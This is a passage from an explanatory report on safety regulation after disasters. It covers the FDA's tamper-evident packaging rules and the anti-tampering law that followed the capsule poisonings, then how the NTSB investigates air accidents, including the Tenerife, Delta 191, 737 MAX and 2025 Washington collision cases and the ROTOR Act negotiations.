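In February 1991 two more people in Washington State died, and another became gravely ill, after taking Sudafed, a decongestant, from packages that met this stricter standard. The FDA's *Tamper-Evident Packaging Requirements for Over-The-Counter Human Drug Products* (1994) describes crude fake capsules that were larger than the real ones, lacked the company's logo and the blue band around the middle, and held yellowish powder instead of white granules. Someone had cut the foil backing of the blister card, and the lot numbers on the card and the carton did not match. The packaging showed evidence of tampering, as the rule required, but the victims still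 took the capsules.

The FDA seriously considered banning hard capsules from over-the-counter sale, or moving them behind the pharmacy counter, but decided to keep them and require manufacturers to seal every one. Many people find capsules easier to swallow, some drugs do not survive being pressed into tablets, and the agency worried that a ban would make buyers think the remaining products were safe from tampering. It also concluded that consumers had to check packages for signs of tampering. It admitted that its strategy relied on assumptions about how consumers behave and that it needed better research to test them.

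The FDA asked whether it should set performance standards based on how likely a buyer was to notice tampering within a given time. Such standards would have filled the gap that Hamm had pointed out a decade earlier. The agency decided against them in its final rule, *Tamper-Evident Packaging Requirements for Over-the-Counter Human Drug Products* (1998), because it feared that fixed measures would discourage new designs.

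The 1998 rule required a seal on every two-piece hard capsule in addition to one tamper-evident feature on the package. It also replaced the term "tamper-resistant" with "tamper-evident", because the old term suggested that packages were hard to break into, when their function was to show a watchful buyer that someone had opened them. The FDA put the one-time cost at $15.5 million, with $5.5 million for machines to seal capsules in the 22 products that still had unsealed ones and the rest for new labels.

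This amendment came more than seven years after the Sudafed deaths, when companies had already made most of the change. In 1994 the FDA listed fewer than 50 over-the-counter products in hard capsules, and manufacturers were sealing 75% to 90% of them. The agency still saw a reason to cover the rest, since a poisoner could substitute any unsealed capsule left on the market for a similar sealed one.

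### The Federal Anti-Tampering Act

The response to the murders combined new packaging with new criminal law. In 1983 Congress passed the Federal Anti-Tampering Act, which made it a federal crime to tamper with consumer products or to falsely report tampering. David Lance, a security manager at the food company Heinz, gave the penalties in the FBI Law Enforcement Bulletin (1988) as fines of up to $250,000 and prison terms from five years to life. The FBI, the FDA and the Department of Agriculture share the investigations. States acted as well. Ziegler's letter recommended an Alaskan bill against tampering with food, drugs and cosmetics, and attributed it to "the Tylenol episode in Chicago".

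The Act let prosecutors punish people whom packaging could not stop. Edward Arlen Marks tampered with Contac, a cold remedy, and other SmithKline Beckman products to profit from a fall in the company's share price. The company spent more than $40 million removing its products from sale, and a judge sentenced Marks to 27 years. In 1988 Stella Nickell received two 90-year terms. Lance had already reported Marks's sentence that April, although HeinOnline calls Nickell the first person convicted under the Act.

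The provisions on false reports mattered because most tampering cases involved no poison. Lance quoted a saying among investigators that "callers don't kill and killers don't call", but a company has to treat every threat as real until it knows otherwise. During one wave of publicity, people made more than 600 complaints of glass in a leading brand of baby food. The FDA inspected over 50,000 jars and found no sign of a manufacturing problem. Many of the complaints came from people who wanted money.

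Lance was sure that the Act deterred some would-be tamperers but conceded that it had not stopped tampering. A severe sentence can deter only people who expect to be caught, and the Chicago killer has never been identified. Police arrested one suspect, James Lewis, who went to prison for trying to extort money from Johnson & Johnson during the panic, but they never established a clear link between him and the murders.

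### What the incident counts show

The FDA stated in 1998 that its 1982 rule had significantly reduced the risk of tampering, but it gave no figures. No controlled evidence isolates the rule's effect. The requirements applied nationwide, so there were no comparable shops or states without them, and the Anti-Tampering Act, the companies' own packaging and the move to caplets all came within a few years of the rule.

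Comparing deaths before and after the rule doesn't show whether it worked, because such murders were so rare before 1982. In the Getty Images clip *Arthur Hull Hayes testifies on new tamper resistant packaging*, Hayes told Congress that in 76 years the FDA and its predecessor had never seen anyone deliberately poison over-the-counter drugs to kill people. Five people died this way in the nine years after the rule, but the rule is very unlikely to have caused the increase. The Chicago murders had shown a national audience how to commit the crime, and nobody knows how many people would have copied it if the bottles had stayed unsealed.

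Complaint counts are no better as evidence. The FDA began compiling them only in 1984, after the packaging deadlines had passed, so they have no earlier baseline. They also rise and fall with press coverage. According to the reference article *Product Tampering*, reports rose from 20 to 200 a month in early 1984 after someone found pins and needles in cookies, then fell to about 10 when the press lost interest. They reached 326 a month after the Westchester death. Lance put the total for 1986 at nearly 1,700 cases of tampering or hoaxes.

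*Tamper Evident Packaging* (Rosette, 1992) reports about 1,800 possible tampering cases a year. About 500 of these were serious claims, and investigators confirmed about 11% of those, or around 55 a year, almost a decade after the packaging rule took effect. Tampering had not ended, but without a figure for the years before 1982, nobody can say whether 55 was an improvement.

All 12 deaths in the FDA's accounts of poisoned over-the-counter drugs involved two-piece hard capsules. Seven occurred in 1982, three in 1986 and two in 1991. The agency knew of no deaths from tablets or liquids, even from the years when seals on them were not required. This suggests that the capsule was a larger part of the problem than the missing seal, and that the move to caplets and sealed capsules may have prevented more deaths than the 1982 rule did. The FDA cited no deaths after 1991 in its 1998 rule, which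 fits this explanation, but several years without deaths are weak evidence when the crime is so rare.

The seals may still have prevented deaths. Death counts don't include cases where a buyer noticed a broken seal and returned the bottle, or where a would-be poisoner gave up.

### How the response fares on the four tests

The 1982 murders depended on buyers not knowing that someone had opened the bottles, and the rule addressed that ignorance. The FDA found visible signs of tampering on some of the poisoned capsules, but in 1982 nobody had a reason to inspect a painkiller before swallowing it. A labeled seal gave people a reason to check and showed them what to look for. It would probably have saved some of the seven victims, but not necessarily all of them, as Elsroth's death suggests.

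The response imposed very little burden. Consumers paid a few cents more per package and could still take products from open shelves. The burden fell most on people who struggle to open packages, and the FDA asked manufacturers to consider people with arthritis when designing the seals.

The requirement is still in force more than four decades later and has become stricter twice. There is little sign that the seals shifted fatal poisonings to other products. Lance counted 12 deaths from drugs and food between 1982 and early 1988; by then, the FDA had attributed ten deaths to over-the-counter drugs. Logan (1993), in *Product Tampering Crime*, counted at least 14 deaths from cyanide in food, drink or drugs over about a decade, while the FDA's count for over-the-counter drugs was 12. The counts differ by two in both cases, so perhaps two people died from poisoned food or drink. After 1982, killers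 mostly continued to poison capsules, getting past the seals.

The response was weakest at preventing variants of the original harm. The 1982 rule covered many products that had not been linked to any deaths, but it required only one barrier for two-piece capsules, the most dangerous product, just as it did for tablets. Most of that gap was closed only after five more deaths, a change of product by the manufacturers and two amendments. Food was outside the rule from the beginning. Dietary supplements are also outside it, and in 1998 the FDA confirmed that its new requirement to seal capsules did not apply to vitamins sold in the same kind of shell.

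## How independent air accident investigation works

The FDA wrote the packaging rule, decided when to amend it and judged afterwards whether it had worked. In aviation, Congress eventually decided that no agency should both make the rules and judge whether they had worked. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft, licenses pilots and runs air traffic control, so a crash may well be partly its fault. An FAA inquiry might have to conclude that FAA inspectors had missed a defect or that FAA controllers had misdirected a flight. A finding that cleared the agency would be hard to believe, even if it were honest.

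In an independent investigation, the investigating body neither regulates nor operates the system and can obtain evidence without the operator's consent. The United States took almost fifty years to settle on this approach.

### From the Air Safety Board to the NTSB

The Department of Commerce, which investigated crashes from 1926, also regulated civil aviation and ran the radio beacons that pilots steered by. This conflict of interest became obvious after an airliner crash in Missouri killed Senator Bronson Cutting in 1935. A Senate committee faulted the department, whose own investigators had faulted the airline. The Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938 gave accident investigation to a three-member Air Safety Board, which could recommend changes but not make rules.

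The Air Safety Board lasted two years. President Franklin Roosevelt abolished it in a reorganisation in 1940 and gave its work to the Civil Aeronautics Board, which also wrote safety rules until Congress created the FAA in 1958. In 1967 the NTSB became a separate investigator again, but it relied on the Department of Transportation, which also contained the FAA, for money and administrative support.

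Congress made the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) independent through the Independent Safety Board Act of 1974. The NTSB quotes Congress's reasoning that an investigator had to be "totally separate and independent" from every other federal agency. The Act also authorised the board to evaluate how well other agencies protect transport safety, according to the NTSB's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026). The board cannot write rules or start enforcement action. This limits its influence but protects its judgement, because if it wrote rules, it would eventually have to investigate a crash that those rules had failed to prevent.

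### The international rule

Many other countries separate the two jobs, partly because of a treaty. The Chicago Convention of 1944 set up the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), now a United Nations agency, and Annex 13 to the convention contains the standards for accident investigation. Under Annex 13, the sole objective of an investigation is to prevent accidents and incidents, and any proceedings to apportion blame or liability must be separate. Since 2016 the annex has also required each country to have an investigation authority that is independent of its aviation regulator and of anyone else who could interfere.

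The country where the crash happened leads the investigation. The airline's home country and the countries that registered, designed and built the aircraft may each send an accredited representative. So when a Boeing crashes abroad, the NTSB takes part, usually with advisers from Boeing and the FAA. The NTSB deals with about 450 new foreign cases a year. A country that receives a safety recommendation from another country's investigators has 90 days to tell them what it will do, or why it will do nothing.

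ICAO cannot punish a country that ignores the annex, and a government can depart from a particular standard by notifying ICAO of the difference.

### From the first call to the recommendation

In the United States, the operator of an aircraft must notify the NTSB immediately after an accident. The same applies to certain incidents, such as a fire in flight or a failure of the flight controls, even if nobody was hurt. The operator must preserve the wreckage and records until investigators take custody of them. Until then, people may move wreckage only to rescue someone, protect the public or prevent further damage to the evidence.

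For a major accident, the NTSB sends a team under an investigator-in-charge, with specialists leading groups on subjects such as engines, air traffic control and human performance. When a board member goes along as spokesperson, headquarters staff prepare a one- or two-page summary of similar crashes and the board's earlier recommendations about them. The flight data recorder and the cockpit voice recorder go to the NTSB's laboratory in Washington. The voice recorder has to be stopped soon after an accident because it records over its oldest audio. The one on the Alaska Airlines flight that lost its door plug in 2024 kept only two hours, and nobody stopped it in time. The NTSB listed the loss of the audio as a separate safety issue.

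The board can subpoena the rest of its evidence, ordering people to testify and companies to hand over records, and a federal court can enforce the order. Its investigation has priority over those of other federal agencies unless the attorney general, after consulting the board's chair, finds signs that the crash was a deliberate crime. The Federal Bureau of Investigation then takes over, as it would in an aviation equivalent of the Tylenol murders.

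The NTSB uses what it calls the party system to bring in organisations whose people or products were involved and that can offer technical knowledge. Typical parties are the airline, the aircraft and engine manufacturers and the pilots' union. The FAA takes part by law in every aircraft accident investigation but may not help to determine the probable cause. Parties supply engineers and pilots, who work in specialist groups under an NTSB leader. They may not send lawyers or insurers, or release information about the investigation without permission. When Boeing briefed reporters on the door plug in June 2024, the NTSB cut off the company's access to its investigative material.

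Parties help establish the facts, but NTSB staff write the analysis without them. A party that disagrees can send the board its own proposed findings. The board puts those submissions in a public docket, along with factual reports, interview transcripts and test results, usually before it reaches a conclusion. It sometimes also holds a hearing where witnesses testify under oath. Its hearing on the January 2025 collision between an airliner and an Army helicopter near Washington took 33 hours over three days.

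At the end of a major investigation, the NTSB's board members meet in public and vote on the findings, the probable cause and the recommendations. But most US accidents involve small aircraft, and in 2025 board members adopted only seven of the 1,357 aviation reports that the agency issued. Staff completed the others under delegated authority.

The board often traces the probable cause of an accident back beyond the immediate physical failure. In the Alaska Airlines accident, a door plug came loose because four bolts were missing. The board gave the probable cause as Boeing's failure to provide factory workers with the training, guidance and oversight they needed to document the removal of parts and put them back properly. It added, as a contributing factor, that the FAA's surveillance and audits had failed to make Boeing fix a repeated problem. Those conditions could have produced other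 defects in other aircraft. The FAA would have found it awkward to make the second finding in an inquiry of its own.

Each safety recommendation goes to a named recipient able to carry it out. If it goes to the Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA, the department must reply in writing within 90 days, stating whether it will adopt the recommendation in full, in part or not at all, and giving reasons for any refusal. Companies and airlines have no such duty. The board then publicly rates the reply. Shepardson (2026) explains in *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’* that the board gives its lowest rating when an agency disagrees with the recommendation, offers an alternative that would not solve the problem, or fails to act in good time. In September 2026 the board rated 11 of the FAA's 33 replies on the Washington collision unacceptable.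 The board could do little more than publish that rating and lobby Congress.

The board can recommend changes before it finishes an investigation. Five weeks after the Washington collision, it issued urgent recommendations about the helicopter route near the airport, and the transportation secretary acted on them at once. Companies and agencies also make changes during an investigation without a formal recommendation. The NTSB counted 320 such safety actions in aviation in 2025, compared with 39 new aviation recommendations.

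### How the law separates learning from blame

Investigators need people to disclose things that a lawyer would advise them not to say. A mechanic who admits to skipping a step may lose their job, and their employer may lose a lawsuit. US law reduces these risks but does not remove them.

The main protection is section 1154(b) of Title 49 of the US Code, which bars the use of any part of a board report as evidence in a civil suit for damages over the accident. Victims can still sue the airline or the manufacturer, but they have to prove their case without telling the jury what the NTSB concluded. The board's regulations distinguish its conclusions from the facts its staff collect, and courts have generally admitted the factual reports. NTSB employees may testify about facts they observed but may not give opinions about the cause. Without the bar, the wording of a probable cause statement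 could be worth millions of dollars to one of the parties, and they would fight over it.

The bar covers only civil suits for damages, so it does not protect anyone from prosecution. Not all countries have one. In 2014 the Court of Appeal in England ruled that a court could admit a report by the British accident investigators in a claim over a fatal crash.

Cockpit recordings have stronger protection because they capture everything the crew said, including private conversation and sometimes their last words. The NTSB may not release the audio. It publishes only the parts of the transcript it considers relevant to the accident, when it holds a public hearing or opens most of the docket. In a lawsuit, a judge may let the parties hear a recording only after finding, in private, that the published transcript is not enough for a fair trial, and must then restrict who can listen. FAA rules also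 prevent the agency from using the voice recorder to fine a pilot or take away a licence. Few other workers are recorded for their whole shift, and pilots would have good reason to resist it if their employer or the regulator could use the recordings against them.

### Why NASA collects the near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Near misses often have the same causes as accidents and are far more common, so they can reveal a root cause before anyone dies. But they leave no wreckage, and often only the people who made the mistake know it happened.

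In December 1974 an airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and flew into a mountain. About six weeks before, a crew from another airline had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same high ground. That airline had warned its own pilots, but there was no national system for warning pilots at other airlines. The FAA started a reporting programme in 1975 and promised not to punish people for what they reported. Pilots and controllers did not trust it, because the FAA could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA took over the reports under an agreement with the FAA, which still pays for the system. NASA does aviation research but has no power over licences.

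The Aviation Safety Reporting System takes reports from pilots, controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and others. NASA's analysts read each report and may call the sender with questions. They then remove names and other identifying details, and return the part of the form with the sender's name so that NASA has no record of it to disclose. If a report describes an urgent hazard, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can fix it. Many of the other reports go into a public database that researchers can search.

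FAA rules forbid the agency to use these reports in enforcement, except for reports of accidents or crimes, which NASA passes on with the names attached. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it may still record it, but it will waive the penalty if the pilot reported it to NASA within ten days. The violation must also have been inadvertent, must not show that the pilot was unfit to fly, and must be the pilot's first in five years.

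This generous bargain lets some careless people escape a penalty. The case for it is that the regulator loses very little. Radar may show the FAA that an aircraft flew at the wrong height, but only the crew can explain that two instructions sounded alike or that a chart was confusing. If every report could lead to a penalty, people would report mainly what the authorities already knew. The system has received more than two million reports since 1976, but their number doesn't measure how common a hazard is, because people choose whether to report and have more reason to do so when they fear a penalty. Counts of tampering complaints had a similar flaw, since they rose and fell with press coverage.

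### Parties with a stake in the result

The party system invites the organisations most likely to be at fault to help collect the evidence. A manufacturer facing hundreds of claims has a strong incentive to steer investigators towards blaming the pilots, and its engineers may be the only people who fully understand the part that failed. In a study that the NTSB commissioned in the late 1990s, the research organisation RAND found that the prospect of litigation could compromise the parties' contribution. It recommended that the board draw more on independent experts at universities and government laboratories. Victims' families also have a stake, but they cannot be parties.

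The NTSB cannot easily do without the parties. In September 2025 it had 416 employees to cover all modes of transport, too few to keep an expert on every aircraft system. The parties also tend to check one another. If Boeing's engineers play down a fault in the aircraft, the airline and the pilots' union have the motive and the knowledge to object. This works less well if all the parties would prefer the same answer, or if one company holds all the relevant data. The board then has to rely on its subpoenas and on staff who know what to ask for.

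### Prosecutors

In some countries, a criminal investigation begins almost automatically after a fatal crash. Italian courts convicted an air traffic controller and several officials after a 2001 runway collision in Milan. In 2006 the Flight Safety Foundation and other aviation bodies issued a joint resolution against treating accidents as crimes. They argued that the threat of prosecution silences witnesses, whose candour does more for safety than a conviction. They made exceptions for sabotage and wilful or especially reckless misconduct.

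Annex 13 requires a separate safety investigation but does not forbid a criminal one. It tells governments to protect voice recordings and witness statements, but allows disclosure if the competent authority decides that the benefit outweighs the harm to future investigations. The argument that fear of prosecution keeps witnesses silent is plausible, and the distrust of the FAA's own reporting programme supports it. It is much harder to establish how much evidence investigators lose this way, since nobody can count the statements that witnesses did not make. Bereaved families can fairly object that a system that never assigned blame would protect executives who knowingly took risks with other people's lives. Separating the investigations only partly answers this objection, by leaving prosecutors free to build their own case.

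### Who can dismiss the board

The 1974 Act made the NTSB independent of the Department of Transportation. The board was always less independent of the president, who nominates its five members for five-year terms, subject to Senate confirmation. No more than three members may belong to one party. Under the Act, the president could remove a member only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", but most of the legal basis for the board's independence from the president is now gone.

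In May 2025 the White House dismissed Alvin Brown, a Democrat, in a short email that gave no reason. Brown sued, and Democracy Forward (2025), a legal group that represented him, argued that Congress may protect the members of expert bodies that do not wield substantial executive power. But on 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court overruled the 1935 precedent that had allowed such protection, in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), a case about the Federal Trade Commission. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* concludes that the decision probably reaches other commissions with executive power, such as the power to sue in federal court, issue binding regulations or adjudicate claims. Chief Justice John Roberts accepted that some offices may have no executive power, but gave the courts and the Federal Reserve as examples, according to Michigan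 Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026).

The NTSB writes no regulations, but it adjudicates appeals from pilots and mariners whose licences the FAA or the Coast Guard has acted against. On 31 October 2026 a federal judge dismissed Brown's case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Brown v. Trump*, the judge held that board members exercise executive power, so Congress cannot protect them from removal.

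By then the president had removed a second member. He dismissed Todd Inman, a Republican, in March 2026, while the board was investigating more than 1,000 cases. The White House cited reports of drinking on the job, harassment of staff and missed meetings. Inman denied all of it, as Funk (2026) reports in *Trump fires NTSB member who calls it a ‘political hit job’*. Funk adds that before 2025 presidents very rarely dismissed board members at independent agencies.

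No public evidence links either dismissal to a finding, and the board has not obviously become more lenient with the government. In January 2026, eight months after Brown's removal, it blamed the Washington collision on the FAA's decision to let helicopters fly close to the airport without safeguards to separate them from airliners, and on the agency's failure to act on warnings. The unacceptable ratings followed in September. Career staff do most of the investigating, and the public docket lets outsiders compare the board's conclusions with the evidence. These arrangements would make a distorted finding easier to detect, but a president could still replace the members who vote on it.

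The board is also short of members. In August the NTSB (2026) announced that its vice chairman, Michael Graham, would retire on 2 October. That would leave three members, Jennifer Homendy, Thomas Chapman and John DeLeeuw, and no new member appears to have joined them by early December. Ryan (2026), in *NTSB Vice Chairman Graham Retiring*, notes that three is the legal quorum, so if another member leaves or is dismissed before a replacement arrives, the board will be unable to vote on the cause of an accident.

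## What accident investigation changed in aviation and where it stalled

An NTSB recommendation takes effect only when someone with authority over aircraft, pilots or airports acts on it. Some recipients act within days, while others take fifteen years or refuse. Crashes in the 1970s and 1980s led to training and equipment that are now standard at airlines. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes and the 2025 collision near Washington, people had information that could have prevented deaths but did not act on it in time.

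### Crew training after Tenerife and Portland

On 27 March 1977 two Boeing 747s collided on a foggy runway on the Spanish island of Tenerife, killing 583 people, the most in any aviation accident. The KLM captain had started his take-off without clearance while a Pan Am aircraft was still taxiing towards him. His flight engineer heard a radio call suggesting that the Pan Am aircraft was still on the runway and asked whether it was clear. The captain, one of KLM's most senior instructors, answered emphatically that it was, and nobody in the cockpit asked again.

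Spanish investigators named the KLM captain's decision to take off as the fundamental cause, but also asked why his colleagues had let him continue, and suggested that his prestige made such a basic mistake hard for them to imagine. The investigators also examined the radio calls. The KLM co-pilot had told the tower "we are now at take-off", which the controller took to mean that the aircraft was waiting in position. The controller told KLM to stand by, but the Pan Am crew transmitted at the same moment and the two calls blocked each other. Aviation authorities later restricted the word "take-off" to the clearance itself, so that pilots could not mistake other instructions for permission to go.

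The next year, a similar failure to speak up contributed to a different mistake by a US crew. On 28 December 1978, United Airlines Flight 173, a DC-8 with 189 people aboard, was approaching Portland, Oregon. The crew felt a thump as the landing gear came down, and an indicator failed to confirm that the wheels had locked. They circled for about an hour while they worked on the problem and prepared the passengers for a rough landing. The plane then ran out of fuel and crashed in a suburb, killing ten people.

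In *United Airlines, Inc., McDonnell-Douglas, DC-8-61, N8082U*, the NTSB (1979) traced the thump to a corroded piston rod. That fault came first, but the wheels were down and locked, and the aircraft could have landed safely. The board found that the probable cause was the captain's failure to monitor the fuel and respond to his crew's remarks about it. It also found a contributing cause, which was that the other two crew members either did not grasp how serious the shortage was or did not get their concern across. The flight engineer had warned that another fifteen minutes would leave them low on fuel, but neither he nor the first officer told the captain plainly that they had to land.

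United already instructed crew members in its manual to speak up at once if they noticed a departure from safe practice, so another written rule would have added little. The board saw the crash as one case of a recurring problem, "a breakdown in cockpit management and teamwork", and recommended training captains to invite their crew's views and other crew members to be assertive. This training became known as crew resource management (CRM). It teaches crews to divide the work during an emergency, so that somebody always flies the aircraft and watches the fuel, and to challenge a captain in clear and increasingly direct terms.

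The board asked the FAA to encourage the training rather than require it, through a bulletin telling FAA inspectors to urge airlines to provide it. The FAA issued the bulletin in November 1979, according to the letters in its *Accident Board Recommendations*. NASA held a workshop for the industry the same year. United adopted CRM in 1981, other airlines followed, and the FAA made it mandatory by the mid-1990s, as John recounts in *Lessons from 1978 Portland plane crash are still saving lives today*.

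The best-known success of crew resource management (CRM) training came in 1989, when an engine on United Flight 232 broke apart and disabled the hydraulic flight controls. The crew and an off-duty instructor steered with engine power alone to a crash landing at Sioux City, Iowa, and 184 of the 296 people aboard survived. The captain, Alfred Haynes, credited CRM, but one flight cannot show whether the training works in general. A 2001 review of 58 studies by the psychologist Eduardo Salas and colleagues found that crews generally liked the training, learned from it and behaved differently afterwards, but found little direct evidence that it reduced accidents. The effect on accidents is hard to isolate because fatal crashes are so rare and so many other things changed in the same years.

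### Wind shear after Delta 191

The case for wind-shear measures is easier to make because they target one physical hazard. Wind shear is a sudden change in wind speed or direction. Its most dangerous form near an airport is the microburst, a column of air that sinks out of a storm and spreads out when it reaches the ground. An aircraft flying into a microburst first meets a headwind, which raises its airspeed, and the pilot may respond by reducing power. Seconds later the aircraft enters sinking air and then a tailwind, and it loses airspeed and lift close to the ground.

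On 2 August 1985, Delta Air Lines Flight 191 flew into a microburst on its approach to Dallas/Fort Worth and crashed, killing 137 people, including a motorist. The first cause the NTSB listed was the crew's decision to continue into a storm cloud in which they had seen lightning. It also cited the lack of specific guidelines and training for avoiding and escaping low-altitude wind shear, and the lack of reliable real-time information about it. Crews at other airlines faced the same two problems. Wind shear had already brought down an Eastern airliner in New York in 1975 and a Pan Am airliner near New Orleans in 1982. The FAA had begun placing wind sensors around airports after the 1975 crash, but the ones at Dallas/Fort Worth raised the alarm only after Flight 191 had crashed.

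Each missing defence led to its own remedy. In 1987 the FAA and a group of manufacturers and airlines produced a training programme that taught pilots to recognise the signs of wind shear and stay away. Pilots caught in it were to apply full power and hold the nose up even as airspeed fell, which goes against a pilot's instinct. Crews could practise this in simulators, in winds that engineers had reconstructed from Flight 191's data recorder. In 1988 the FAA required airlines to provide wind-shear training and fit warning systems. NASA flew a Boeing 737 into microbursts to test sensors that could detect them ahead of the aircraft. From the mid-1990s the FAA installed Doppler radars, which measure wind inside a storm, at dozens of airports.

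In July 1994, while safeguards against microbursts were still being introduced, USAir Flight 1016 crashed in one at Charlotte, North Carolina, killing 37 people. Charlotte did not yet have its new radar, and a software flaw kept the aircraft's own warning system from sounding. No US airliner has crashed in a microburst since. Storms have not become rarer, so training, onboard warnings and radar very probably explain most of the improvement, though nobody can say how much each contributed.

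### Fatality risk since 1968

Arnold Barnett, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), measures air safety as the risk of death per passenger boarding. His worldwide estimates cover both accidents and deliberate attacks. The latest update runs to 2022 and appears in MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*.

| Period | Passenger boardings per death |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 |
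| 1978–1987 | 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

The risk fell by a factor of about 39, or roughly 7% a year. In an earlier paper, *Aviation Safety*, Barnett used statistical models to separate real patterns from chance and found that risk in 2008–2017 was less than half that of the previous decade. The last row of the table is less reliable because it covers only five years, during which one China Eastern crash accounted for 123 of the 153 passenger deaths in the two safer of Barnett's three groups of countries.

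Barnett credits technology, extensive training and the work of bodies such as the FAA and the NTSB, but does not try to say how much each contributed. Some of the improvement owes little to accident investigators. Manufacturers had strong commercial reasons to build jet engines that rarely fail, and satellite navigation began as a military project. The decline was fairly steady, with no obvious sudden drop after CRM or the wind-shear rules, as one would expect if many small improvements were adding up.

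Still, technology and investigation are hard to separate. Engineers had worked for decades on the collision avoidance system, one of Barnett's examples of technology. In 1987, the year after an airliner and a small aircraft collided over Cerritos, California, killing 82 people, Congress ordered US airlines to install it. Simulators would have improved pilot training in any case, but many of the emergencies that pilots now practise in them come from accident investigations.

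Differences between countries also suggest that better aircraft are only part of the explanation. In 2018–2022 the risk per boarding in Barnett's least safe group was 36.5 times that in the safest, although airlines in both fly many of the same Boeing and Airbus models. Training, maintenance, air traffic control and regulation probably explain much of the gap, and investigation influences all of them. But the least safe group includes Indonesia and Ethiopia, so its record contains two crashes that began with a design approved in the United States.

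### The 737 MAX crashes

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people aboard. On 10 March 2019 another 737 MAX, operated by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed soon after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. On both flights a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS, flight-control software that repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to pull it up. Boeing had designed MCAS to rely on one sensor at a time and had left it out of the pilots' manual.

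Indonesian investigators published their final report in October 2019, a year after the first crash and seven months after the second. A year is not slow for an inquiry of this size, and the investigators had already made the danger public in November 2018, when their preliminary report described the repeated nose-down commands in the Lion Air aircraft's flight data. The day before that aircraft crashed, a different crew had the same trouble with it and regained control by switching off the motor that MCAS used, but their maintenance log did not describe everything that had happened.

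The FAA first reminded pilots how to deal with unwanted nose-down commands. In December 2018 its analysts estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software, and grounded it only after the second crash.

Investigators had no power to ground the 737 MAX. Their preliminary findings helped only if the FAA or another country's regulator judged the danger serious enough to stop flights before the inquiry ended. That judgement was harder than it looks now, because Boeing and the FAA believed a trained crew could handle the fault. But both already knew about the design weakness they were relying on pilots to make up for, and Boeing was already working to remove it.

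### Warnings before the Washington collision

On 29 January 2025 an Army Black Hawk helicopter and American Airlines Flight 5342 collided half a mile from Reagan National Airport, near Washington, killing all 67 people aboard both aircraft. The NTSB's analysis, which its chairwoman sent to Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026), identifies several proximate causes. The helicopter's instructor pilot twice told the controller that he had the airliner in sight, but neither he nor the other pilot realised they were about to hit it. They were flying at about 278 feet where the route's limit was 200 feet. One controller was handling both helicopters and airliners, although enough staff were on duty to separate the jobs.

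The board also examined the helicopter route. Even a helicopter that kept to 200 feet over the river's eastern shore would have passed only about 75 feet below an airliner approaching runway 33. The FAA had never designed the routes to keep helicopters clear of airliners, though some Army pilots believed that the published altitudes did so.

Blocked radio transmissions, a problem at Tenerife, also recurred. Seventeen seconds before the collision, the controller told the helicopter crew to pass behind the airliner, but one of them pressed a microphone key and blocked the instruction. The FAA had issued a standard in 1994 for equipment to prevent such blocking, but only one manufacturer obtained approval under it.

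The FAA had many chances to notice that the helicopter route was dangerous. In 2013 a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area. Controllers at the airport then proposed moving or eliminating that part of the route, and they repeated the proposal in later years. Members of their working group did not recall senior management explaining why the FAA did not act. When the group asked the FAA to mark danger areas on the helicopter chart, the agency refused because "hotspots" was a term for ground movements.

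Radar records from 2018 to early 2025 also showed 348 occasions when a helicopter on the routes by the airport came within 500 feet of an aeroplane. An automated FAA system produced 874 reports of possible risk around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. FAA reviewers mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule, and they classified none of the reports as a near midair collision. The Army had no programme for monitoring its helicopters' flight data and did not know that its crews routinely flew too high.

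The near-miss reporting that worked well in other cases failed here at the last step. Pilots and controllers filed reports, but the FAA, which received them, was judging routes it had drawn and traffic it controlled. After the crash, the FAA took only three days to act on the NTSB's urgent recommendations and remove the dangerous section of the route from its charts. Controllers had been asking for something similar since the 2013 near miss.

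### The ROTOR and ALERT bills

The NTSB made 74 findings and 50 recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA and eight to the Army, according to *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026). The most contested recommendation concerned ADS-B, a system in which aircraft broadcast their positions. US rules already require most aircraft near busy airports to carry the transmitter, ADS-B Out, but not the receiver, ADS-B In, which shows pilots the traffic around them. In the NTSB's simulation, a receiver would have given the airliner's crew their first alert 59 seconds before the collision. The crew's existing system alerted them about 20 seconds before the collision, and the alert did not include the helicopter's location.

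The Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act in December 2025. It would have required ADS-B In by the end of 2031 and restricted the military's freedom to fly without broadcasting. The Pentagon withdrew its support for the bill the day before the House vote, citing unspecified "unresolved budgetary burdens and operational security risks", according to OPB's *U.S. House rejects aviation safety bill after Pentagon abruptly withdraws support* (2026). On 24 February 2026 the House voted 264 to 133 in favour, one vote short of the two-thirds majority that the fast-track procedure required, as Reuters' *US House fails to pass aviation safety bill after Pentagon drops support* (2026) reports.

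House committee leaders had their own bill, the ALERT Act, which covered more of the recommendations but did not at first require ADS-B In across the same airspace. Two days after the vote, the NTSB (2026) told them it could not support the bill in that form. The committees met with the board over several weeks and rewrote the text. On 25 March, the NTSB said the new version would address its recommendations once agencies implemented it. The House passed the bill in April.

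Negotiators agreed on the civilian provisions in November, while the military ones were still in dispute, as Walsh (2026) reported in *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*. On 7 December they announced a complete deal under the ROTOR name. Walsh (2026), in *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements*, sets out the main terms:

- Aircraft that must carry ADS-B Out would also have to carry and use ADS-B In by 31 December 2031.
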